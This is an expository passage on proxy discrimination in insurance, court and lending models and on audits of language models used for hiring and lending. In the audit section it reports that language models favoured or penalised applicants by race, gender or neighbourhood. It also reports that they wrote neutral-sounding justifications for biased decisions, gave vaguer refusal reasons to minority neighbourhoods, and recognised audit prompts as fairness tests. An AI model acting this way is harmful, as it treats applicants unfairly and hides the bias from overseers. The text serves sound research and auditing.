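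Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, give a health insurance example small enough to check by hand. In their invented portfolio, women make up 85% of smokers but only 30% of non-smokers, and they make more claims than men in both groups.

| Claims per person | Women | Men | Price with gender deleted | Price with a fixed gender mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
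| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

If an insurer deletes gender, it charges smokers 0.229, which is 85% of the women's rate plus 15% of the men's. The price for smoking then includes a charge for probably being a woman. If the insurer instead weights the two rates by the share of women and men in the whole portfolio (45% and 55%), the surcharge for smoking falls from 0.053 to 0.016, which means about 70% of the original surcharge was a charge for gender.

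### Training with the attribute and predicting without it

The fixed gender mix is one case of a general correction. Let m(x, s) be the prediction of a model trained with the protected attribute. A model trained without it estimates the average of m(x, s) weighted by P(s | x), the probability of each group given the person's features. The proxy effect enters through those weights. The correction replaces them with weights w(s) that are the same for everyone:

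corrected score = Σ w(s) · m(x, s)

Economists, computer scientists and actuaries have all proposed versions of this formula, which differ mainly in the choice of w.

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, set the attribute to its population average. They tested this on a US programme that uses statistical profiles to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment. According to the Upjohn Institute, federal law has required states to run such a system since 1993, and people it selects must take part in job-search assistance or risk losing benefits. Pope and Sydnor argued that their method removes proxy effects and predicts better than a model that omits every contentious feature.

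Yang and Dobbie adapted this method to criminal justice and called it colorblinding-inputs. It appears in the third row of the lender's table. The method keeps each feature's predictive power among people of the same race and removes the part that comes from signalling race. The simple version gives each feature the same weight for everyone, so if a feature predicts differently in each group, its weight is a compromise between them.

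Their other algorithm, minorities-as-whites, trains the model on white people only and applies it to everyone. In the formula, w puts all its weight on one group. The artificial lender would learn 2X from the group S = 0 and use it for both groups. The slope is right, but the average score is 3 when average risk is 4.5. This underestimate matters to a lender setting prices, but not to one that only needs a ranking.

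The two algorithms can also produce different slopes. In Yang and Dobbie's invented example, 80% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants have a criminal record. A record adds 70.7 percentage points to the predicted chance of missing court if race is deleted, 54.1 points under colorblinding-inputs and 66.6 points under minorities-as-whites. Which algorithm is better depends on why the groups differ. Yang and Dobbie suggest that the relationship estimated from white defendants alone may be more trustworthy if biased policing has distorted the records of Black defendants but not those of white defendants. They acknowledge that the choice of reference group is a value judgement.

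Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, propose a version called train-then-mask. The developer trains a classifier on all the features, gives everyone the same value of the protected attribute, and then adds to every score the constant that makes the yes-or-no decisions most accurate on a validation set. Their definition of latent discrimination resembles the example of the two applicants above. A model has latent discrimination if it reverses the order in which the best unrestricted model ranks two people from the same group. The masked model avoids such reversals if the unrestricted model is separable, meaning that it combines the other features into a single number before taking account of the group, and a higher number always gives a higher score. If a feature raises the score in one group and lowers it in another, no single ordering can match the rankings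 in both groups.

They tested the method on three public datasets: an income survey, German credit records, and data on reoffending from the COMPAS risk tool, which US courts use. The results with a linear classifier were as follows.

| Dataset (protected attribute) | Accuracy: deleted | Accuracy: masked | Selection-rate gap: deleted | Selection-rate gap: masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (sex) | 82.4% | 82.3% | 16.3 points | 9.2 points |
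| German credit (age) | 73% | 74% | 23 points | 19 points |
| COMPAS (race) | 76.5% | 76.6% | 22 points | 20 points |

The accuracy figures for income look better than they are, since predicting a low income for everyone would be right 75.6% of the time. Still, masking gave smaller gaps than deletion in all three datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy. With neural networks, which aren't separable, masking reduced reversals but did not eliminate them. On the German data, 26% of same-group pairs changed order under masking and 33% under deletion, compared with 0% and 1.6% for the linear classifier. Masking therefore has the weakest guarantee for flexible models, which are also the best at reconstructing a missing attribute.

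The method does not aim to equalise selection rates. Ghili and colleagues imagine a college that treats applicants from one group worse than equally qualified applicants from another. The first group still has the higher admission rate because its test results are so good. Equalising admission rates would hurt that group further. Training with the attribute isolates the penalty, and masking the attribute then removes it, so the group's lead in admission rates widens.

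Lindholm and colleagues leave the choice of w open and show that the formula works with any statistical model. That choice affects whether an insurer's premiums cover its claims. In the smoking example, weighting by the portfolio's actual gender mix covers only 110.8 of the 112 expected claims, because gender and smoking interact. Raising the weight on women from 44.8% to 48.3% closes the shortfall. Women account for 53.6% of claims but would pay 47.8% of the total if the insurer deleted gender, and 45.7% under the original mix. The insurer must know each policyholder's gender to estimate m(x, s), but not to quote a price afterwards.

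### A test on New York defendants

Yang and Dobbie tested their algorithms on records from New York City's courts. Judges there decide whether to release defendants before trial, and under state law the only legitimate concern was whether the person would return to court. The sample was 264,379 cases between November 2008 and November 2013 in which a Black or white man was released before trial. Black men made up 76% of the cases and missed a court date in 16% of theirs, compared with 10% for white men.

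The inputs resembled those of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that at least forty US jurisdictions had adopted. They included age, current charges, earlier convictions, earlier failures to appear and average income in the county of arrest. Every listed input was correlated with race, so a rule against using any feature that correlates with race would have left the model with no inputs.

When the model included race, being Black added 3.5 percentage points to the predicted chance of missing court for otherwise similar defendants. Removing race changed the other weights only slightly. For example, a drink-driving charge then lowered the prediction by 7.2 points instead of 6.4, partly because white defendants were more likely to face one.

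Yang and Dobbie then simulated releasing the 50%, 70% or 90% of defendants with the lowest predicted risk, and reported the Black share of those released. From these shares we can calculate, to the nearest hundred, how many Black defendants in the sample each algorithm would detain.

| Share of all defendants released | Race used in the score | Race deleted | Colorblinding-inputs | Minorities-as-whites |
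|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 116,400 | 108,600 | 107,400 | 107,600 |
| 70% | 72,800 | 67,600 | 66,900 | 67,700 |
| 90% | 24,800 | 23,800 | 23,600 | 23,300 |

At a 50% release rate, deleting race keeps about 7,800 more Black defendants out of jail than using it openly does. Colorblinding-inputs keeps out about 1,200 more, a further reduction of about 1%. At a 70% release rate, minorities-as-whites does slightly worse than deleting race. Most of the improvement comes from keeping race out of the score, which commonly used tools already do. The abstract's claim that both algorithms substantially reduce the number of Black defendants detained relative to those tools is therefore somewhat overstated.

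The benefit came with almost no increase in missed court appearances, though. At a 50% release rate, 8.38% of those released missed court when the model ignored race, and 8.40% did under colorblinding-inputs. Yang and Dobbie estimate that across the city, colorblinding-inputs would have released 3,500 more Black defendants over the five years, with 76 more missed appearances. Minorities-as-whites would have released 3,100 more. When they predicted rearrest instead, the increases were 3,300 under colorblinding-inputs and 7,600 under minorities-as-whites, so the choice between the two algorithms can matter more than the choice to correct at all.

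The simulations cover only defendants whom judges had chosen to release, and nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved. The model is also weak, explaining only 4.5% of the variation in missed appearances with race and 4.3% without it. The New York data thus show that proxy effects exist in a realistic set of inputs, but not how large they are in other settings. A lender with thousands of features could find much larger effects.

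### Where the corrections break down

All these methods require the model to separate the effect of the group from the effects of the other features. If a postcode identifies the group exactly, a weight of 3 on the postcode fits the data as well as a weight of 3 on S. If the algorithm puts the weight on the postcode, fixing S for everyone removes none of the group's effect. Lindholm and colleagues describe the same problem with schools. An insurer cannot estimate the claims of men who attended a girls' college, because there are no such men. It must either drop school as a feature or assume, with no way to check, that the difference between men and women is the same at every school.

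The legal scholar Talia Gillis raised a related objection, which Yang and Dobbie discuss. Gillis applied the averaging method to lasso regression, a technique that discards features that add little to the prediction. Lasso kept race in some random samples of the training data and discarded it in others, and when it kept race, the weight varied. The correction therefore depends on which sample is used. Gillis concluded that lawmakers should stop trying to regulate what goes into such models.

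Yang and Dobbie reply that a developer can remove each feature's association with race before giving the features to the algorithm, so that the algorithm doesn't determine whether race is used. Minorities-as-whites also avoids the problem, because its training data contain only one group. The first approach, however, removes the association between debt and group by subtracting each group's average debt. Two applicants who both owe 2 then have adjusted debts of 1 and 0, and if the lender scores them on the adjusted figures, the applicant from group S = 0 scores 2 points higher. The gap between the groups disappears, but the lender now needs to know everyone's group and treats equal debts unequally. A linear model can avoid this by learning its weight from adjusted debts and applying it to actual ones. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge that more complex models need more work.

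Training with S does not necessarily correct errors in the data. Suppose the lender's records overstate the debt of each member of the group S = 1 by half a unit. Training with S still produces a weight of 2 on recorded debt, so these members score 1 point too high compared with others who owe the same. Yang and Dobbie concede that they know of no systematic way to deal with such errors.

They say the same methods do not directly address label bias. In the simplest case, though, the correction helps. If the records overstate the risk of S = 1 by 2 points, deleting S raises the weight on debt to 3, because that weight picks up both the bias and the real difference between the groups. Training with S leaves the weight on debt at 2 and puts all the bias in the weight on S, which the correction neutralises. Everyone's score is then 1 point too high, but the ranking is correct. The correction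 no longer works if the bias varies with debt, for instance because branch managers are especially impatient with members of S = 1 who owe a lot.

### When removing the attribute hurts the protected group

So far, the protected group has had the higher recorded risk, and removing S from the score has lowered the group's average score. If the protected group has the lower recorded risk, then by the same algebra removing S raises its average score and leaves the group worse off.

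The standard example is gender in criminal risk assessment. Yang and Dobbie note that tools that use gender generally predict higher risks for men than for women, as one would expect if women reoffend less often than men with similar records. If they do, a tool that ignores gender overstates a woman's risk, because it bases her score partly on how men with her record behave.

We can reuse the lender's numbers to show the size of the effect. Let X be an index of past convictions, let S = 0 for women and S = 1 for men, and let the risk of reoffending again be 2X + 3S + noise. Women's average risk is 2. Their average score is also 2 if the tool uses gender, but it rises to 3.2 if the developer deletes gender, and to 3.5 if the developer trains the tool with gender and then averages over it. Deleting gender makes the tool put extra weight on convictions, because a long record is partly a sign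 of being a man. That extra weight keeps women's average score lower than it would otherwise be, and the averaging method removes it.

Scoring everyone as if they were women would correct women's scores but lower men's by 3 points. A woman and a man with equal records would still get the same score, although the man's risk is higher. If a court has a fixed number of places in a programme for low-risk defendants, women would therefore gain nothing. Only a score that uses gender at prediction time can rank the woman as lower risk than the man.

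Among risk assessment tools, the Public Safety Assessment leaves out gender, while COMPAS includes it. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, quoted by Yang and Dobbie, argue that equitable risk assessment often requires explicit attention to protected characteristics. Critics object that using gender punishes men for the conduct of other men. Both sides describe a real effect, since a tool that ignores gender overstates the risk of women as a group, and one that uses it scores an individual man higher because of his sex.

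Lindholm and colleagues similarly point out that swapping the labels "woman" and "man" in their smoking example about insurance makes men the disadvantaged group. Their formula doesn't depend on which group has suffered injustice. If women smoked less than men but still made more claims, deleting gender would hide part of the risk of smoking, and the corrected price would be higher for smokers. A builder therefore has to check the direction of the effect to know whom a correction will help.

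### The case for blindness

Someone can accept all the algebra and still want the attribute kept out altogether, because S only stands in for disadvantages that the lender has not recorded. A member of the group S = 1 with rich parents has none of the disadvantages behind the lender's weight of 3, but a model that uses S adds the 3 anyway. Virginia's sentencing commission reasoned this way when it designed its risk tool. It had found race highly predictive of reoffending, but it accepted some loss of accuracy and left race out because race was "standing in" for deprivation, poor schools and limited job opportunities, which it could not measure.

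Blindness is also easy to check, because an outsider can confirm that a database has no race column. If a developer promises to use race only in training, the outsider has to trust the developer's code and everyone with access to the data. People may also have good reason not to tell a lender or a court their ethnicity, and according to Yang and Dobbie, US credit rules generally bar lenders from asking. The attribute may also add little accuracy. In a major study of violence among psychiatric patients, the researchers reported that their models "differed only trivially in accuracy" with and without race.

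That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a feature can have little effect on accuracy but a large effect on who is selected. In New York, at a 50% release rate, dropping race raised the rate of missed appearances only from 8.35% to 8.38%, but it raised the Black share of those released from 63.6% to 69.5%.

The objection to judging people by their group, on the other hand, is a strong reason to keep S out of the final score, but not a reason to avoid using S in training. Under colorblinding-inputs or train-then-mask, two applicants with the same features get the same score whatever their group, just as they do when the lender deletes the column. But deleting the column lets the algorithm guess applicants' group from their debt and penalize them accordingly. Someone who objects to the 3 because it treats individuals as samples of their group should also object to the 0.6, which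 does the same thing less openly and penalizes some people for a group they don't belong to.

The data scientists Indrė Žliobaitė and Bart Custers argued in 2016 that developers need sensitive data to build a non-discriminatory model but not to apply it. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz reply that such a procedure still "explicitly discriminates" to prevent the effects of discrimination. Yang and Dobbie dispute that description.

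A defender of deletion can also reply that the 0.6 is real information. Among all applicants, each extra unit of debt does go with 2.6 more points of risk. The corrected model makes larger errors, and the lender bears the cost. The defender is right about this, but statistics can't settle whether the lender should give up that accuracy. That depends on whether one thinks a guess about someone's group is an acceptable basis for a decision when the group itself is not.

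Jon Kleinberg and colleagues share this concern about accuracy, but they would let the model use race fully, to rank people as accurately as possible within each group, and then set a separate threshold for each group to reach the desired mix. Yang and Dobbie agree that this method achieves any given mix more accurately than their own algorithms, but doubt that it is lawful. The method also gives up the principle that people with the same features should get the same decision.

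Training with the attribute does not necessarily equalise results between groups either. The lender's corrected scores still differ by 2 points on average between the groups, because their average debt differs. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) constructs an insurance price that is free of proxy discrimination but fails all three of the most popular group-fairness criteria. A builder who wants to equalise results between groups will need different methods from those that remove the group's influence on the weights.

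On balance, training with the attribute and withholding it at prediction is the better default when the protected group has the higher recorded risk and the features overlap enough between groups to separate their effects from the attribute's. To find out how much this matters before committing to it, the lender could ask a sample of past borrowers to volunteer their group, fit the model to that sample with and without S, and compare the weights. If the weights barely change and both models accept the same people, the lender can delete the column and avoid holding sensitive data on everyone else. If the decisions differ, the comparison will show which applicants are affected and which features are responsible.

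## Finding proxies and deciding what counts as one

Fitting a model with and without S shows which features carry information about the group, but not which of them the lender should treat as proxies. Debt differs between the groups, and so does almost anything else the lender could record. Nearly everyone condemns proxy discrimination, but people define it differently. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, found definitions based on statistical association, causal effects and intentions, and concluded that the term covers a cluster of related concerns.

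*Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) discusses two hypothetical cases that illustrate the disagreement. In one, the law forbids a life insurer to use genetic information, but the insurer's algorithm charges more to members of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. In the other, a bank's algorithm is not given applicants' race but uses their postcodes to predict repayment, and as a result rejects a disproportionate share of Black and Latino applicants.

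### Five definitions

| What makes a feature a proxy for S | Support group (S is genetic risk) | Postcode (S is race) |
|---|---|---|
| It correlates with S | Yes | Yes, where neighbourhoods are segregated |
| Its predictive power comes from S | Yes | Only in part |
| It correlates with S and influences the output | Perhaps not, if few people belong | Yes, if its weight is large enough |
| Past discrimination explains its link with S | Probably not | Yes |
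| Someone chose it in order to select by S | No | No |

Correlation is the simplest test for a proxy and the least selective. Every listed input to the New York court model correlated with race, so all of them would count as proxies. The result also depends on the population, since a feature could be uncorrelated with race across Georgia but strongly correlated with it in Atlanta. Tschantz warns that an auditor with so many measures and populations to choose from could "go proxy fishing", and treats correlation as a matter of degree.

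*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) gives the second definition. A neutral practice is proxy discrimination if its usefulness to the firm derives "at least in part" from the fact that it burdens the protected group. Support-group membership predicts insurance claims because members often carry the gene, and an insurer that knew everyone's genes would learn little more from membership. In Prince and Schwarcz's version of the case, the Facebook group campaigns for African Americans' access to testing for gene variants that raise the risk of cancer. Black applicants may then pay more on average, but membership is a proxy for genes and not for race, because it would probably predict claims just as well among people of the same race.

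Postcodes are harder to classify. Hellman takes the definition to require that all of a feature's predictive power come from S, which rules out postcodes because they also reflect income and wealth. The definition's words "at least in part" suggest a looser reading, on which only some of that power must come from S. For the artificial lender, the weight on debt is 2.6 when S is left out of the model and 2 when it is included, so 0.6 of the weight comes from the group. Debt is therefore a proxy only on the looser reading.

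Datta and colleagues proposed the third definition in 2017, which requires some part of the model both to correlate with S and to influence the output. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson adapted it to linear regression in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018). They measure association by that part's squared correlation with S, and influence by the variance of that part of the score divided by the variance of the whole score. They advise against setting the threshold for either measure much above 0.05.

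Rare features can fall below both thresholds. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to the support group, and half of the members carry the gene variant, compared with one in 200 of all applicants. The squared correlation between membership and the variant is then 0.049. If membership adds 200 to a premium, and premiums have a standard deviation of 100, the influence of membership is 0.004. Both values are below a threshold of 0.05, so the insurer would be cleared even though each member pays 200 more.

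Historical definitions give the opposite answers in the two cases. Hellman earlier proposed that a feature is a proxy if it correlates with S because of past discrimination or injustice. That fits the postcode, but people with a genetic disease would probably seek each other's company even in a society that had never mistreated them. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson holds a similar view but doesn't require any correlation today, only that past acts of discrimination explain why the feature picks out the people it does.

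The narrowest definition comes from US constitutional law. Massachusetts gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil-service jobs when almost 98% of veterans were men. In *Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that this was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had adopted the preference because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it. By this standard, a learning algorithm hardly ever uses proxies, because nobody tells it to exclude a group.

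### Why the choice is a moral one

Hellman argues that analysing the word "proxy" cannot settle what counts as one, because people use it in all these ways. They want to know whether a decision based on the feature should face the same scrutiny as one based on S itself. The answer matters a great deal in US law, where disparate treatment is much harder to justify than disparate impact. European law can also treat some proxies as direct discrimination.

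What counts as a proxy depends partly on what discrimination is. Hellman imagines Jack, who sincerely rejects race as a reason for hiring anyone but unconsciously sees a black candidate, Jamal, as less qualified, and hires Jane instead. Jack discriminated by race if discrimination depends on what caused his decision, but not if it depends on the reasons he thought he had. An algorithm has no reasons of its own, so the view based on reasons leaves only the intent definition of a proxy, while the view based on causes leaves the other definitions open too.

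What counts as a proxy also depends on why the law protects the trait. Prince and Schwarcz discuss purposes that include sharing risk across society and limiting the effects of past discrimination. If the law protects genetic information so that everyone shares the cost of bad luck, charging support-group members more defeats that purpose, regardless of past discrimination. If the law protects race to undo past exclusion, using a postcode to predict default can defeat that purpose even when the postcode is also predictive for reasons unrelated to race. A builder may therefore need different definitions of a proxy for different traits.

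Hellman thinks the law protects traits such as race and sex because treating people differently on those grounds is especially likely to demean them. In her view, a feature is a proxy for a trait if using it would express much the same thing as using the trait itself. Having attended Wellesley, a women's college, is a proxy for sex. Being the first in one's family to go to college is not a proxy for race, even if a university favours such applicants to admit more Black and Latino students. The postcode is a less clear case, because many people know that lenders have a history of refusing loans by area on racial grounds.

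This test works best for features whose social meaning people recognise. Small weights on dozens of shopping habits can together identify a person's race, but they have no such meaning. The test therefore seems likely to miss the kind of proxy that learning algorithms are best at finding. Johnson thinks one can establish what a feature is about without first deciding what is wrong with using it. Hellman replies that Johnson may be answering the moral question after all, because Johnson tests this theory on cases that feel "morally dubious".

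### Measuring what the features reveal and what the model uses

Definitions based on intent or history require evidence about people, such as records of why a bank chose its features. The other definitions use quantities a builder can calculate from a sample of people whose group is known.

The usual first step is to train a second model to predict S from the features, then test it on people who were not in its training data. In the artificial lender's data, debt alone predicts an applicant's group correctly 69% of the time. Accuracy is misleading when the group is small, so a better measure is how often the model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member. Random guessing would score 50% on this measure, and debt scores 76%. A high figure shows that the features could reveal the group, but the lender's score may not use them that way.

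Comparing the lending model's weights with and without S shows where a feature's predictive power comes from. In an extreme example from Fagan's *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025), a bank's model uses surname changes and the number of joint bank accounts, each of which explains half of the variation in defaults. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both features lose all their predictive power.

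The result depends on what else is in the model. If the lender recorded the family wealth behind the group difference of 3, features that merely signal the group would lose their weight without anyone adding S. Recording wealth is better than any statistical correction because it replaces a guess about the applicant's group with information about the applicant. The comparison fails when a feature identifies the group exactly, as do the corrections that train with S.

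Checking features one at a time can still miss a proxy made of many weak signals. Yeom and colleagues therefore search through combinations. A linear score is a sum of terms, one for each feature. They take any part of that sum, keeping between none and all of each term, and call the result a component, P. The search looks for the most influential component among those that correlate strongly enough with S:

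maximise Var(P) / Var(score), subject to Cov(P, S)² / (Var(P) · Var(S)) ≥ ε

Here ε is the smallest squared correlation that counts. The search can keep part of a term because a component with, say, 70% of a term may correlate more strongly with S than one with all or none of it. The exact problem can be hard to solve, so Yeom and colleagues also give an approximate version that replaces the component's standard deviation with the sum of its terms' standard deviations, which is never smaller. If this version finds nothing, the model contains no proxy at the chosen thresholds, but anything it does find may be a false alarm. Their algorithm ran in under a second.

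The artificial lender's twelve shopping signals, which help to predict default only by revealing the group, show why combinations matter.

| Part of the score | Squared correlation with group | Influence | Share of weight lost when S is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shopping signal | 0.06 | 0.004 | 100% |
| All twelve signals | 0.43 | 0.08 | 100% |
| Debt | 0.20 | 0.77 | 16% |

With both thresholds at 0.05, no single signal has enough influence to count as a proxy, but the twelve together do. Debt also counts as a proxy, although most of its weight reflects risk unrelated to the group. For such cases, Yeom and colleagues let the user exempt a feature that has a good justification, provided that other features don't combine with it into a much stronger proxy.

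They tried the method on the Chicago police department's Strategic Subject List, which scores people's risk of involvement in a shooting. They had no access to the original model, so they fitted their own using eight inputs and data on 290,085 people. Their model explained about 80% of the variation in the scores and contained only weak proxies for race. Components whose squared correlation with race was at least 0.03 had an influence of no more than 0.11, and those at 0.05 or above had an influence below 0.01. Gang membership was the input most strongly linked to race, and exempting it left no component with a squared correlation above 0.033. Whether it deserves an exemption depends partly on how the police decide whom to record as a gang member. Those decisions may be biased, and the method doesn't examine them.

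A second model, which predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities, gave very different results. Yeom and colleagues removed every direct measure of race, leaving 90 features. The best single feature had a squared correlation of 0.73 with the communities' racial make-up, but a combination of 58 features reached 0.85 and had an influence of 0.34. The predictions were also more strongly correlated with race than actual crime rates were (0.65 against 0.48). Averages for whole communities often correlate more strongly than the traits of individuals, so these figures may overstate what a lender would find in data on individuals.

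Comparing the groups' average scores is easier than searching inside a model, but it can miss discrimination. Yeom and colleagues use the example of a police model that overstates the risk of one race. Suppose someone lowers the scores of arbitrarily chosen members of that race until the averages match. The members whose scores stayed the same are no better off, and a search inside the model can still find the part that harmed them.

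### Why deleting one proxy often fails

The obvious response to finding a proxy is to delete it and retrain. To see the effect, suppose the lender also has a neighbourhood index that differs between the groups by two standard deviations. Like the shopping signals, the index helps predict default only by indicating the applicant's group. On its own, it identifies the group correctly 84% of the time. The table gives the gap between the groups' average scores when the lender withholds S and uses linear regression.

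| Shopping signals available | Gap with the index | Gap after deleting it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.67 | 2.60 | 1.07 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 3.50 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 4.50 | 4.40 | 0.10 |

With twelve signals, the index accounts for 1.0 of the gap of 4.0, but deleting it narrows the gap by only half that amount. Without the index, the model's errors differ more between the groups, and any remaining feature that correlates with the group can reduce those errors. Minimising error therefore raises the weight on each shopping signal from 0.125 to 0.19 and the weight on debt from 2.25 to 2.38. With sixty signals, there are so many substitutes for the index that deleting it hardly changes the gap.

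Prince and Schwarcz expect this to happen whenever the law bans the use of a trait that predicts the outcome and nothing else in the data captures the same information more directly. They write that banning the obvious proxies causes algorithms to "locate less intuitive proxies". The crime model is an example, because exempting any one variable made little difference when related variables formed proxies nearly as strong. A lender that deletes its postcode column may get a model that appears fairer but treats the groups almost as unequally as before.

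Deletion can still work when a model has few features, as in the first row of the table. The lender has to retrain the model and measure the gap again after each deletion, because the old weights are a poor guide to how the new model will behave. It may also lose useful information if the deleted feature predicts default for other reasons. Fagan suggests comparing the total proxy power of whole models and removing proxies when doing so doesn't reduce accuracy. This fits the arithmetic better than a list of forbidden features, because it would count the sixty signals as well as the index.

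### Text has no column to delete

Large language models make the problem harder. An employer can give one a résumé and ask whether to interview the applicant. The résumé may not state the applicant's race, but it has a name, a writing style, a list of schools and perhaps a club or a second language.

These cues can strongly indicate a person's group. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave four language models 504 résumé versions with names, affiliations and languages chosen to suggest a racial or ethnic group. The models named the intended group in at least 98.5% of answers for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but in only 48% for Native American and 8% for White versions, where they mostly answered that they could not tell.

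Removing the name from a résumé can leave other cues to race. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added one line to anonymised résumés about membership of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly White (Georgetown or Emory). This line biased the models' decisions, but the reasoning they wrote before answering gave only neutral-sounding justifications. A college also signals prestige and region, so race may not explain the whole effect. But the effect shrank when Karvonen and Marks suppressed the models' internal representation of race, which suggests that race was a large part of it.

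Researchers had earlier raised the same concern about dialect. According to Keita and colleagues, Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024 that models suggested less prestigious jobs when the text was in African American English, and that instructions to be fair hid the bias at a surface level. Those models are now old, and more recent audits have mostly used names.

### What recent audits find

Auditors usually cannot retrain a commercial language model without S, so they borrow a method from field experiments on employers and send the model two applications that differ only in a cue such as the name. In one of those field experiments, with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

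Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this kind of test on fourteen models, using 24,024 pairs of candidates for 6,006 real job postings. Each model had to decide whether to offer a candidate a telephone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, said yes to White names 2.12 percentage points more often than to Black names, and to men 1.92 points more often than to women. None of the thirteen models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names or men. Nine of them significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and most of those tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations, though they tested only one model from the older generation.

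Bias that is small in a simple test may grow when the prompt includes more detail. Karvonen and Marks found that models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet showed little bias when prompts warned against discrimination. When they added a real company's name and a description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, differences in interview rates reached 12 percentage points. The differences consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

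Their remedy resembles giving every loan applicant the average value of S. They found the directions in the model's activations that separate the groups, and shifted each applicant's activations to the midpoint along those directions. This brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting they tested. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which employers that rent a commercial model seldom have.

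The most careful name-based test found almost no difference between groups. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of its 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than White names on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant after correction either. When the models ranked job candidates, the study could rule out a penalty for Black names larger than 0.052 places. Its limits for lending and triage were looser, at 0.132 and 0.232 places, so it could have missed smaller penalties there.

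Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the design of an audit can matter as much as the applicant's group. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places. When the models compared two otherwise identical applications side by side, they rated them as tied every time, whether the names suggested different races or the candidates had different hobbies. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. These comparisons reveal no preference, so Vohra and Ravikiran based their ranking results on lists that mixed the names with applications of varying quality.

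A model that treats names equally when choosing whom to interview may treat them unequally in another task. Keita and colleagues asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Part of the gap came from wording, because the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions used ones such as "empathetic". When the wording was identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

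Neighbourhoods produced the largest gaps. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 mortgage applications that US lenders had refused in 2023. Each model received two versions of every application. One kept the original neighbourhood, where a large share of residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian. The other substituted a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. Three of the four models refused the original version more often, by averages of 12.0, 8.8 and 4.1 percentage points. The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York.

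That gap appeared in Llama-3.1-8B, which had favoured Black names more than any other model in Gao and colleagues' hiring test. A model can therefore favour a minority group in one task and disadvantage minority neighbourhoods in another, so auditors who change only names may learn little about how a model treats postcodes.

These mortgage figures probably overstate what a working lender would see. The prompt stated the neighbourhood's minority percentage, so the models did not have to infer it from an address. It also left out credit scores and savings, which may have given the neighbourhood more weight. The models were much smaller than the leading ones, and three of the models tested had been trained on a format that the prompts did not use.

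Telling the models to be fair did not reliably reduce the gap. An instruction to ignore the neighbourhood cut Llama's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points but slightly increased the gap for another model, Qwen2.5-7B. Telling Llama to act as a fair-lending examiner raised its gap to 14.1 points.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused the two versions almost equally often but gave different reasons. Among applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York that it refused in both versions, it gave the reason "Other" in 51.3% of cases, compared with 7.7% when the neighbourhood was mostly White. An applicant can do little with that reason, and an auditor who looked only at approvals would have missed the difference.

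Paired tests isolate the effect of a cue by keeping qualifications the same, but real applicants from different groups often differ in both cues and qualifications. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built 60,800 résumés from US population statistics so that names, addresses, education and experience vary together as they do among real workers. They then split a group's score gap into one part that runs through education and experience and another that runs through name and address. If one part adds five points and the other subtracts five, the total gap is zero even though the model penalises people for their names or addresses. The split depends on the auditor counting an address as a proxy and a degree as a qualification, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that other classifications are possible.

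## Measuring the disparity with the right controls

An auditor testing a language model can invent two applicants who differ in a single cue, but the real applicants in a lender's past decisions differ in many ways at once. Auditors who study such decisions usually control for some of these differences by comparing people from different groups who are alike in those respects. The disparity they measure depends heavily on which differences they control for.

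### Too few controls and too many

The earlier lender has 100 applicants in each group, and their risk of default depends only on debt. Suppose the lender now accepts only applicants who have both low debt and a landline telephone. Having a landline is unrelated to default. At every level of debt, 90% of group A and 60% of group B have one.

| Applicants compared | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Gap |
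|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 72 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 48 points |
| Low debt | 72 of 80 | 24 of 40 | 30 points |
| High debt | 0 of 20 | 0 of 60 | 0 |
| Low debt, landline | 72 of 72 | 24 of 24 | 0 |
| Low debt, no landline | 0 of 8 | 0 of 16 | 0 |

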